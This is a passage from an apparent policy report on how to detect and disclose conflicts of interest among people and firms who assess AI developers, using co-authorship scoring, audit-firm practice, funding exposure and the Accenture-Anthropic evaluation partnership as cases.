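Conferences choose different time windows. The examples in OpenReview's guide use five years, as does ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* (2022), a policy for computational linguistics. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used three years in 2026. OpenReview's software counts in calendar years. With a five-year window in October 2026, it would count a job that ended in 2022 but ignore one that ended in December 2021. A job with no end date always counts, and so does an email address under the default rule.

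Organisers can also change the rule. *How to create your own Conflict Policy* lists three built-in options, called Default, NeurIPS and No, and explains how to write another. Under the NeurIPS option, named after another large conference, ties to co-authors and co-workers expire, but ties to family and advisers do not. This option also ignores internships by skipping any job whose title contains the letters "intern". It would therefore skip a job such as "Head of Internal Evaluations", so an evaluator that borrowed the code should fix this first.

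Software can't find every tie, so conferences still ask for declarations. ICML tells reviewers to enter relatives, close friends and doctoral advisers, but they needn't enter co-authors of papers already in their profiles. Reviewers can choose to show sensitive conflicts only to the people who run the conference. This approach would also work well for an assessment organisation, because reviewers would spend their time on ties that no record contains and could disclose a relationship without telling their colleagues.

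### Why it transfers poorly to a large company

A conference paper usually has a handful of authors, whereas the company under review in an AI assessment may have thousands of staff.

If an organisation ran OpenReview's software with every employee of a developer entered as an "author", the software would pool the domains of all the places where any of them had recently worked or studied. If one engineer had left Stanford in 2024, the software would flag every reviewer who had recently been at Stanford, including those who had never met anyone from the developer. With thousands of employees, the pool would include most leading AI departments and all the rival developers. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the reviewer's jobs only with the developer's own domains.

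Co-authors are harder to deal with. Let p be the share of a reviewer's possible co-authors who work for the developer, and k the number of people with whom she has recently written papers. The chance that any one co-author works elsewhere is 1 − p. If the ties are independent of each other, the chance that all k of them work elsewhere is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^k

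With p = 3 per cent and k = 40, this is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70 per cent. The table gives the result for other values. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or k for reviewers of AI safety.

| Share of possible co-authors at the developer | 10 co-authors | 40 co-authors | 100 co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99% |

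Forty recent co-authors is a modest number in a field where a single paper can have dozens of authors. A check that flagged 70 of every 100 reviewers would barely help a manager decide which of them to worry about. It would also penalise experienced reviewers, since those with the most co-authors often know the subject best.

The assumption of independence is wrong, because colleagues tend to write papers together. Suppose the 40 co-authors came in ten groups of four, and each group had a 3 per cent chance that all four worked for the developer and a 97 per cent chance that none did. The chance of at least one hit would fall to 26 per cent, although the average number of hits would stay the same. But 3 per cent may be too low for this field, because a safety researcher is more likely than a typical computer scientist to have written papers with a developer's safety team. She is also more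 likely to review that team's work.

### Weighting ties by recency and closeness

A yes-or-no check for co-authorship treats all shared papers alike, but a score can separate close ties from weak ones. Two researchers who wrote a paper together last year probably know each other well, while two of the 200 co-authors on a 2022 paper may never have exchanged an email.

One simple score gives each tie a weight of

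1/(n − 1) × ½^(t/2)

where n is the number of authors on the paper and t is its age in years. The first part spreads each author's attention over her fellow authors, and the second halves the weight every two years. Suppose that one reviewer wrote a two-person paper a year ago with the head of the developer's evaluation team. Her score is 1 × 0.71, or 0.71. Another reviewer was one of 200 authors of a four-year-old paper, six of whom now work for the developer. Each of those ties has a weight of about 0.0013, and all six add up to less than 0.01. A simple count would rank the second reviewer as six times more conflicted than the first, but the score reverses the order by a wide margin.

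Weighting also reduces the number of flags. If one in ten ties to the developer is both close and recent, and the organisation flags only those, p falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A reviewer with 40 co-authors then has about an 11 per cent chance of having at least one such tie. This figure is also illustrative, but a manager can talk to 11 reviewers in 100 far more easily than to 70.

The two-year half-life and the penalty for long author lists are both guesses. An organisation could test them by checking whether the conflicts it later confirmed had high scores. The formula also gives some old ties too little weight. A reviewer's doctoral adviser from ten years ago may still be her mentor, yet a two-person paper from that time would score only 0.03. The NeurIPS option would solve this problem, because under its rule ties to advisers and relatives never expire.

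The organisation can also narrow which of the developer's staff it checks for ties to the reviewer. For a review of a developer's biology safeguards, ties to the team that built the safeguards and the executives who approved them matter most, and a tie to an engineer who designs the company's data centres matters much less. The developer would have to supply a list of the relevant staff, because outsiders rarely know who worked on what. The developer could leave people off the list, but an evaluator can compare it with the names on the developer's published papers and ask about obvious gaps. The score at which the organisation acts is a separate decision that depends on what the reviewer will do and who could replace her.

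### How audit firms check investments

The records used to find co-authors rarely show share ownership. Accounting firms have long had to check for it, because an auditor is not allowed to own shares in certain companies the firm audits.

A large firm keeps a list of restricted companies, and software compares it with the investments that staff record in an internal system. Intapp, which sells such software, describes connecting directly to the brokerages where partners hold their investments and automatically checking those holdings against the latest list. Olson (2024) says in *5 Challenges to Disclosing Financial Interests for Independence*, published by another vendor, that the files arrive every business day. Daily updates matter because a lawful holding can become prohibited overnight when the firm wins a new client. Vendors have an interest in praising these systems, so their descriptions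 are better evidence of how the systems operate than of how well they perform.

Smaller audit firms often have no automated system for these checks. The quality-control standard QC 1000 would require one at any firm that audits more than 100 listed companies and similar issuers. The CAQ, an American audit industry body, told the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that some mid-sized firms had no such system and were still choosing one (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB has since begun to reconsider whether all of the standard's costs are necessary (PCAOB, 2026).

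Automation has not made declarations complete. Some firms require everyone from manager upwards to report financial relationships with all listed companies, and then test a sample of those reports. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024) describes a "high rate" of managers, directors and partners who had not reported everything, even though they certify each year that they have followed the rules. It gives no percentage. The finding resembles the one at PricewaterhouseCoopers a quarter of a century earlier. A brokerage feed can't entirely prevent such omissions, because it covers only the accounts that a person has connected.

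According to the same document, problems with independence accounted for 7 per cent of the inspectors' written comments on possible deficiencies in 2021, 9 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2023. Part of the rise may come from closer inspection, since in 2023 the inspectors began to check independence at every firm they visited. Most of the independence comments concerned paperwork, such as missing approval from a client's audit committee. Only 9 per cent of the independence comments in 2023 involved a prohibited financial relationship.

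A small evaluator can copy the restricted list at almost no cost, because a good declaration form already names the companies. With 40 reviewers, a manager could compare the list with their brokerage statements by hand, so the daily feeds would add little.

Another inexpensive check is to compare timesheets with declarations. The PCAOB found that some audit teams had not checked whether everyone who charged time to an audit needed to confirm their independence, and that others had not checked participants from outside firms. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake with a contractor who joins for a week to write biology questions. Comparing the declarations with a list of everyone who logged hours on the project or had access to the model would reveal anyone who had never filled in a form.

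### Private shares and funds

A brokerage statement would show a reviewer's shares in Alphabet or Microsoft. It usually won't show shares in a private developer, because former employees often hold those through an account run for the company. Tax returns may not show them either, since they generally record income and sales, and a reviewer who keeps her shares may have no income or sales from them to report.

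The developer has the best record of these shares, because it has to know who owns it. A reviewer could authorise the developer to confirm in writing whether she holds shares, options or stock she has yet to earn. The evaluator would then have a source that doesn't depend on her memory. However, the developer would learn who is going to assess it. This hardly matters for embedded evaluators, whom it already knows by name. For reviewers whose names the organisation keeps from the developer, an outside accountant could send the developer a list that also names people who are not on the project.

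Even the developer's own register can miss a reviewer's stake, because investors sometimes buy into a private company through a fund or a company set up for that purpose. The register then lists the fund, and only the fund's manager knows who its investors are. An American reviewer with a stake in such a fund normally gets a yearly tax form that names the fund but not the companies it has invested in.

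The evaluator could ask the fund's manager only whether the fund holds any of the companies on the restricted list. Some managers will refuse to answer. The file should then record the holding as unresolved, because "none found" would suggest that someone had checked what the fund holds.

### Telling people apart

Record matching depends on telling apart researchers who share a name, such as Wang Wei. A database can merge two people into one profile, which makes a reviewer appear to have another person's ties. It can also split one person's work between two profiles, which hides real ties from anyone who checks only one.

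*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why Chinese names are especially difficult to tell apart. The 100 most common family names cover about 87 per cent of the population, and most people have no middle name to distinguish them. International databases usually print names in Pinyin, the Latin spelling, in which many different names look the same. In the researchers' collection of 65,241 Chinese physics papers, 81,177 distinct names in Chinese characters became 68,601 in Pinyin.

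The resulting errors can be large. OpenAlex, a free database of research, credits one profile named Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites the profile as a possible failure to tell authors apart. If an evaluator matched a reviewer to that profile, the reviewer would appear to have co-authors almost everywhere.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, measured more ordinary errors. They sampled 900 Chinese and 900 American researchers who had published in leading journals. In the commercial database Clarivate, 147 of the Chinese researchers and 104 of the Americans had more than one identifier. Forty identifiers in the Chinese sample each covered several people, compared with five in the American sample. In OpenAlex, 87 Chinese and 54 American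 researchers had several identifiers, while 72 Chinese and 108 American researchers had none that Zhao and Chen could find. An organisation that acted on hits without checking them would therefore question reviewers with Chinese names more often than others, only because of how their names are spelled.

A database's measured accuracy in matching papers to authors depends heavily on which names the test includes. DBLP, a database of computer science papers, is nearly perfect on some names and clearly worse on others. *Evaluating author name disambiguation for digital libraries* (2018) tested it on different people who share a name. When DBLP attributed two records to the same person, it was right about 85 per cent of the time. For authors who had published under several versions of their name, it connected about 92 per cent of the pairs of records that belonged together.

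Newer name-matching methods do better. Researchers often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that the method finds). In *S2AND* (2021), a new method scored 90 per cent on a version of this measure, compared with 78.4 per cent for the system then used by the search engine Semantic Scholar. She et al. report 89 per cent for names in Chinese characters and 88 per cent for names in Pinyin, but they tested only 80 pairs of names, and the two people who labelled the pairs at first agreed on only 70.

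Another weakness of their method is that it treats two records with the same name as one person if they share a co-author or an institution, if one cites the other, or if their papers are very similar. It would easily merge the records of two people called Wang Wei in the same laboratory. This matters for conflict checks when the laboratory works with a developer, because an evaluator then needs to tell them apart. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in data on transport research. A search for researchers whose work was wrongly split between profiles produced 164 candidates. Only 14 were clear enough to resolve by hand, because looser rules could not distinguish one person with two profiles from two people with the same name at the same institution.

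An assessment organisation can avoid many matching errors about its own reviewers by showing each one the papers it has found and asking her to correct the list. It can't do the same with thousands of the developer's employees, so a match based only on an employee's name needs a second fact, such as an email address or a photograph on a staff page, before anyone asks the reviewer about it.

### Detecting collusion from behaviour

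An organisation could look for the effects of ties instead of the ties themselves. Computer scientists have tried this with collusion rings, groups of conference reviewers who secretly arrange to help each other's papers. Nobody has a reliable list of real rings, so researchers usually test detection algorithms by adding simulated rings to conference data.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether algorithms could detect collusion from bids, in which reviewers indicate the papers they would like to review. They used data from one conference with 596 reviewers and a partly synthetic set with 2,483. When they planted rings of ten, the best algorithm's output overlapped with the planted ring by only 31 per cent on average. They measured overlap as the number of people in both the output and the ring, divided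 by the number in either. An algorithm that named ten people, five of them correctly, would score 5/15, or 33 per cent. A conference that acted on the best algorithm's output would therefore accuse about as many innocent people as guilty ones. The researchers concluded that popular existing tools cannot effectively detect collusion from bids.

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, had more success using the reviews themselves. Their first test removes the reviews written by a suspected group and recalculates which papers the conference would accept. If the conference accepts 100 papers, and removing the reviews reduces the number by group members from ten to six, the group's influence is four percentage points. The test repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size. If b of these have at least as much influence, the p-value is (1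 + b)/201. The researchers require a value below 0.01, so at most one random group can have as much influence as the suspects. Two further tests look for unusually harsh reviews of competing papers and for unusual disagreement about the group's own papers.

In simulations based on 2,594 submissions to a 2021 conference, the three tests together detected most planted rings once the rings had about 20 members. Each test flagged fewer than 1 per cent of innocent groups. The data did not identify the real reviewers, so the researchers had to invent who reviewed what. The results apply to groups that somebody already suspects. Without a suspect, a conference would have to search an enormous number of possible groups. The researchers narrow the search by first sorting reviewers into clusters with similar research interests and institutions.

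Neither method carries over well to AI assessment. Both need many reviewers making many separate judgements, whereas five people may spend two months on a single AI report and sign it together. The method of Rabinovitz and colleagues also requires an honest majority, and a ring of 20 would be half of an organisation with 40 reviewers. But removing a reviewer and rechecking the result works with a group of any size. If five reviewers each record a rating before they discuss a risk report, their manager can check whether the conclusion would change without the one who used to work for the developer. If it would, the manager has reason to look more closely at her tie, though the change wouldn't prove that she was biased, since she may have understood something that the others missed.

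Deception can also get past identity checks for a time. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that investigators uncovered 94 reviewer profiles involving fake identities.

### Language models as screeners

A language model could read a reviewer's CV, search the web and summarize her ties to a developer. It might find links that a program comparing lists would miss, such as an acknowledgement in a paper or a talk at a company event. No known published test from 2025 or 2026 measures how many real conflicts a model finds this way, or how many false ones it reports.

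In the closest work, which concerns names, Zhao and Chen used language models with web search to decide whether two email addresses belonged to the same researcher. They then treated the models' answers as correct when scoring the databases. The study therefore can't be used to measure how often the models were wrong, and any mistakes they made would appear as errors in Clarivate or OpenAlex. Rabinovitz and colleagues used a smaller language model only to measure how similar reviewers' interests and institutions were. Such similarity is useful for choosing whom to examine, but it isn't evidence of a tie.

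An organisation that wants to use a model could test it on reviewers whose ties it already knows. It would remove their declarations, ask the model to find the ties, and count the misses and false alarms. Until it has done so, a person should open the source behind every hit, because a model can confuse people who share a name as easily as a database can. Using a developer's model to look for ties to that developer also creates a conflict of interest. An evaluator could avoid this by using a rival's model or one it runs on its own computers, which would also keep its reviewers' names away from the developer.

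### Old records, missing records and privacy law

Outdated public profiles can cause false alarms and miss new conflicts. Someone who left a developer in 2020 but never entered an end date still appears to work there, while the profile of a reviewer who accepted a job with the developer last week doesn't show it yet. Papers can also be out of date, since one published this month may describe work finished a year ago.

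Some records that would reveal a tie were never created. In *Beyond coauthorship*, only about 56 per cent of author-paper pairs had an ORCID number, which should settle who wrote what, though the share in AI may differ. Developers also keep much of their research secret, so a contractor who worked on an unreleased model may have no public link to the company. If a search finds nothing, there may be no tie, or there may be no record of one. The organisation should note which databases it searched and when, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a quick search for a thorough one.

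Privacy law limits how far an organisation can check declarations against other records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data even if they are already public. An organisation must have a lawful reason to collect the data, should collect no more than it needs, and must generally inform the people concerned. Keeping a file on thousands of a developer's employees, most of whom will never meet a reviewer, is hard to defend under those rules. It is safer to run the comparison, keep the few matches and delete the rest. Asking reviewers for consent may not be enough, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. In the United States, an employer that buys a background report from an outside company generally needs the person's written permission.

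Relatives are the most sensitive case because they did not apply to be reviewers. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to publish their declarations of interests online. The court objected to publishing the names of partners and close relatives, partly because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, which EU law specially protects. The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act must publish its experts' declarations, so it will probably face the same limit. It could still disclose that an expert's close relative works for a named developer and keep the relative's name in a private file.

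## Money that reaches the assessing organisation

A reviewer can truthfully write "none" under every item of a declaration form and still have a conflict of interest through her employer. Suppose a developer supplies a third of an assessment organisation's income. The reviewer owns no shares in the developer and knows nobody there, but her colleagues' jobs and part of her salary depend on its payments. Her managers can also soften an assessment without her help, because they decide which risks the team tests, who joins it, how long it works and what the summary emphasises. Finding this kind of conflict requires examining the organisation's income as well as the reviewer's.

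### How the money arrives

Fees are the most direct channel. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessment organisations are small and may come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer. The hope of more work next year may influence an organisation more than the current fee, but only the fee appears in the contract. Outsiders seldom see the contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes contract language that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the fee counts as confidential, the evaluator can't disclose it without that consent. In financial auditing, by contrast, American listed companies must publish what they pay their auditors each year and list audit fees separately from other fees.

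Developers also give assessment organisations free model access and computing credits, which reduce their costs without appearing as cash income. The developer's usage records would show how many tokens an organisation used, and the public price of those tokens gives a rough value. If an organisation receives no money from developers, spends $5 million a year and uses free tokens that would have cost another $2 million, developers supply 29 per cent of its resources. An American charity's tax return probably wouldn't reveal this, because charities generally leave donated services out of the revenue they report. Early access to an unreleased model has no public price, so its value can't be estimated from usage records.

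An organisation may have other contracts with the developer, such as consulting work or an agreement to sell the developer's products. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year, and Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen had ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Research on financial auditing is divided over the effect of such incentives, although Koivula and Tlaie say it shows that they "systematically bias findings". In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at American companies that bought more consulting from their auditors, while DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

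Companies announce many of these AI contracts in press releases, since both sides usually want the publicity. The releases rarely give the amounts, and companies don't announce work that either side wants to keep quiet.

A developer may buy a stake in an assessment organisation, or the organisation may own shares in the developer. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but it can own shares in a developer. A company's share register lists its owners, but it omits anyone who has paid for a right to future shares, a common way to invest in young companies. It also omits bonuses tied to the developer's financial performance, which would reward a reviewer much as shares would. Koivula and Tlaie mention such bonuses as another risk.

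Donations are the hardest money to trace because they can pass through several intermediaries. An early investor in a developer might give shares to a foundation, which funds a grant-making charity, which makes a grant to the assessment organisation. American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns. The assessment organisation's own return is less useful, because most charities can remove donors' names from the public copy. If a grant comes from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, the charity reports the grant but not whose account it came from. Tax returns can also appear almost a year after the period they cover.

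Developers have the best records of fees, credits and contracts. Reuters reports that OpenAI wants developers and assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. A developer could disclose much of this by publishing one list of everything it pays or gives to each assessment organisation.

### Charging market rates or refusing payment

Apollo Research and METR have taken opposite positions on payment. Apollo Research believes evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they would in larger and more established industries. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "a fair market value", at least until better ways of funding evaluations exist. It refuses any work where payment depends on the outcome, and any "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

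There is a good case for this position. An evaluator that charges the normal price owes the developer no favours, and the ban on grants stops a developer from buying goodwill with an unrelated gift. Fees also let an organisation grow with demand, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators with too few resources may achieve little.

When a ban stops payment from depending on the findings, the main remaining risk is the loss of future work. If a developer pays an organisation $500,000 for each evaluation and orders two a year, a harsh finding could cost the organisation $1 million a year in later orders, even though it is still paid for the current one. The ban can't prevent this, because the developer needs no reason to hire somebody else next time.

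"Fair market value" is also hard to establish in a market with few buyers and sellers, so a developer could overpay without anyone noticing. Apollo's published rule covers grants and investments but does not mention sales of other products. Apollo promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on its website, and it is unclear from the rule whether a developer that Apollo evaluates may buy it.

Readers could judge how much Apollo depends on each client if it published their shares of its income. The international ethics code for accountants uses a similar measure and requires an audit firm to take extra precautions once a listed client has supplied more than 15 per cent of its fees for two years in a row. AI evaluators would often exceed that limit because they have so few possible clients. Even an organisation with five clients that paid equal fees would get 20 per cent of its fees from each.

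METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, with a small share of its income coming from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. METR considers independent funding crucial to its freedom to choose promising research, and believes it helps keep that research accurate.

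Developers could still withdraw METR's free tokens and its access to models. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments in six months, so it could probably buy at least some of the tokens. But that would remove only the smaller of these two sources of pressure, because METR can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to give it.

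An assessor that refuses payment may still share control of the text with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

METR's rule on donors also leaves a gap. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but the rule, as worded on its website, does not exclude former employees who kept their shares or outside investors. Critics have claimed that wealth of this kind already reaches METR. Readers need to know how large such a link is to judge how much it matters.

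### Look-through exposure

Bak-Coleman, who mapped the links between investors, charities and evaluators, doubts that a developer's investors lose their influence over its evaluators when the money passes through a charity. A link alone doesn't show how much money is involved, because a donor with 1 per cent of her wealth in Anthropic and a donor with half of her wealth there are both linked to the company.

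Look-through exposure estimates the size of these links. It is the share of an assessment organisation's income that comes, through its funders' holdings, from wealth tied to the developer. Let s be a funder's share of the organisation's income and h the share of that funder's assets held in the developer. For n funders, the exposure is

s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

In this hypothetical example, an organisation has two funders with shares in the developer:

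| Funder | Share of income | Share of funder's assets in the developer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All others | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

The 16 per cent figure shows how much the organisation's income depends on the developer's share price. If the shares lost half their value and every funder gave in proportion to its wealth, Funder A would lose a quarter of its assets and cut its donation by a quarter, which would cost the organisation 7.5 per cent of its income. Funder B's cut would cost it another 0.5 per cent. The total loss would be 8 per cent, which is half of 16.

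Look-through exposure measures how much of an organisation's income depends on the developer's value, but not how much control a funder has over the organisation. If a harsh assessment reduced the developer's value by 5 per cent, the same organisation would lose only 0.8 per cent of its income, which is unlikely to influence many people. If funder A disliked the assessment and stopped giving, the organisation would lose 30 per cent of its income. Funder A would have that power even if it owned no shares in the developer. Its shares give it a possible motive to stop giving, but it may not care about the share price, or it may have promised the money for five years. Funder A's shareholding does not by itself give the developer any power over funder A's grants.

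An organisation should therefore publish the proportion of its income that comes from its largest funder, alongside its look-through exposure. It should also calculate that exposure separately for each developer it assesses, because a funder with shares in a rival might gain from a harsh assessment.

The funders' holdings are the hardest figures to find. Protos reports that the latest available tax return of Good Ventures Foundation, a large American charitable foundation, shows $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of listed stocks, but puts private investments under generic headings. The return doesn't name Anthropic, so a reader can't tell whether those investments include it. An analyst can still give a range. If a funder supplies 30 per cent of an organisation's income and has 20 per cent of its assets in unnamed private investments, the exposure through that funder is between zero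 and 6 per cent.

Valuations of private companies change quickly. Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle. According to Protos, Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, a share that could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. An exposure calculated from the older estimate could be too low by a factor of more than ten.

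### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has business ties to Anthropic that a measure of look-through exposure would barely capture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the arrangement on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

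Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency of this work" and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

The two companies were already selling AI services together. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own teams and sales strategy. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a jointly funded centre inside Accenture to design more. Accenture now offers its customers "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic.

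A serious safety problem in Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales. If Faculty discovered the problem, its report could hurt other parts of Accenture, which employs Faculty's reviewers. Accenture also has a reason to want such problems found, since it would have to answer to customers if a product it had recommended failed. But it could serve that interest by warning Anthropic privately, whereas the public depends on what Faculty publishes.

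A calculation based on fees from Anthropic would miss most of Accenture's financial ties to it. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, which Anthropic has not said it will, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. Customers who buy Claude services from Accenture pay Accenture directly, so their money doesn't count as income from Anthropic. For Faculty alone, $200 million would be a much larger share, which is a good reason to calculate dependence for the unit that does the assessment as well as for the whole company.

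On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity. The letter asks that evaluation organisations meet at least three conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should not have "other significant commercial business" with those companies.
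- They should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

The letter does not require evaluators to work for free, so Apollo's fees are compatible with it. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and neither company is known to have made payment depend on the findings. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the letter, as Tom's Guide also pointed out. The letter does not define "significant", so Accenture could argue that its business with Anthropic is too small a part of its revenue to qualify. That argument is weak, because Anthropic described itself in its announcement as one of Accenture's "select strategic partners".

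The letter also asks for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after unflattering findings. Direct payment by Anthropic could meet this request if the contract guaranteed several years of work, but the terms are not public.

In October, Anthropic published its own test of independence, which says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass this test and still fail the letter's, because a company of its size can have valuable business with Anthropic without depending on it. The letter's condition detects conflicts better, since a company may want to keep business it could survive without.

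Anthropic's statements include some safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can assess other developers. Anthropic has since added METR and SecureBio, and readers will be able to compare their findings with Accenture's where the evaluators examine the same risks. Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less reliant on Anthropic but gives it a conflict of interest in assessing OpenAI too.

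None of these safeguards separates Faculty's reviewers from the people who sell Claude. Anthropic said in September that many details of embedded evaluation were still being worked out. Two that matter here are whether Faculty's managers could earn more if Accenture sells more Claude services and whether anyone in the joint business group can see a report before publication.

Anthropic may have the right to approve Accenture's reports. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms. Reuters does not say whether Accenture counts as new. If Accenture does, it would need approval from Anthropic, its business partner, to publish criticism of Anthropic's product.

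Anthropic would have trouble finding another large firm without such ties. Deloitte and PwC are also among its consulting partners, which it is supporting with programmes and funding. A strict reading of the letter would probably exclude all three firms and leave most of the work to much smaller organisations. A looser reading would admit them, but readers would then need to know how much each firm earns from Anthropic and from selling Claude.

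## Former employers, future jobs, personal ties and shared beliefs

An assessment organisation that took no money from developers could still employ a reviewer who used to work for one, or who shares a flat with someone who works for one now. Payment records seldom show such ties. A past job usually appears on a public profile, and people with strong beliefs about AI tend to publish them, but a friendship or the hope of a job may leave no record.

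### Former employers

A past job is easy to find, but it doesn't show what still connects the reviewer to the developer. She may own shares in the company, have signed a contract that limits what she can say, or be fond of her former colleagues.

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, or in rights to shares, which employees earn over several years. A former employee generally keeps what she earned before leaving. She often can't sell it, because a private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people from AI companies usually have to wait before they can cash out. A reviewer who used to work for a developer may therefore be unable to end her conflict of interest, even if she wants to.

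The dates on a reviewer's profile show when she left the developer. If the developer hasn't let former staff sell shares since then, she probably still owns all the shares she left with. If it has, the organisation arranging the review should ask how many she sold. Some holders promise their shares to charity, which removes the personal gain but not the whole conflict, since a reviewer who cares about the charity still wants the shares to rise.

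The same shareholding can matter more in one assessment than in another. A reviewer with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $20,000 on paper if her critical report lowered the developer's value by 1 per cent. If her finding delayed a major model and the value fell by 20 per cent, she would lose $400,000.

Restrictive contracts are harder to find than shares. Under a clause in OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The clause had no end date, so until May 2024 a signatory who became a reviewer risked her shares each time she published an unfavourable finding about OpenAI. She could not mention the agreement either, so outsiders could not have known whether she was silent because of it or because she had no criticism to make. The visible signs came from people who refused to sign. *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees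 can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, implied on a blog that he had given up a large sum by refusing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the clause existed but said that he hadn't known about it and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Cybernews' *OpenAI walks back restrictions in employee exit contracts* cites a later Vox report that Altman had signed documents in April 2023 giving the company "near-arbitrary" power to take shares back.

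On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their earned shares, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. According to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, OpenAI released people from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. A reviewer with a mutual clause may still have to keep to it.

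These changes concerned criticism. Former staff still have to protect OpenAI's confidential information, which can distort an assessment without making the reviewer lenient. A reviewer might know from her old job that a safeguard failed in testing but be unable to use that knowledge, and readers wouldn't learn that the assessment had left it out. An assessment organisation should ask anyone who left OpenAI before the changes whether she has a written release, and ask every former employee of a developer whether confidentiality will prevent her from using relevant information.

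Loyalty to former colleagues can be detected only indirectly, from time spent on the same team. A related problem is that former employees may end up reviewing their own work. American audit rules address this by barring someone who leaves a company for its audit firm from helping to audit any period in which she worked there. A similar rule for AI would have to depend on what a reviewer worked on rather than when she worked there. A developer may reuse a 2024 safeguard in a 2026 model, so a reviewer who helped build it could be judging her own work long after she left.

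### Future jobs

When a reviewer signs her declaration, there is no record yet of a job she will get in two years, and she may not know about it herself. Even a question about informal approaches from employers would not reveal that she hopes for a job. If she knows that the developer hires evaluators, that hope could tempt her to be lenient.

Let q₁ be her chance of a job after a lenient assessment, q₂ her chance after a harsh one, and G the extra pay. Her incentive to be lenient is then

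(q₁ − q₂) × G

In an invented example, a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of a job with the developer if her review is lenient (q₁) and a 15 per cent chance if it is strict (q₂). If the job pays $400,000 a year more than her current one, leniency raises her expected pay by $20,000 for each year in the job. If the developer prefers to hire rigorous critics, q₂ is larger than q₁, and hoping for a job would make her stricter. A check can establish that a developer often hires evaluators, but not what a particular reviewer expects from it.

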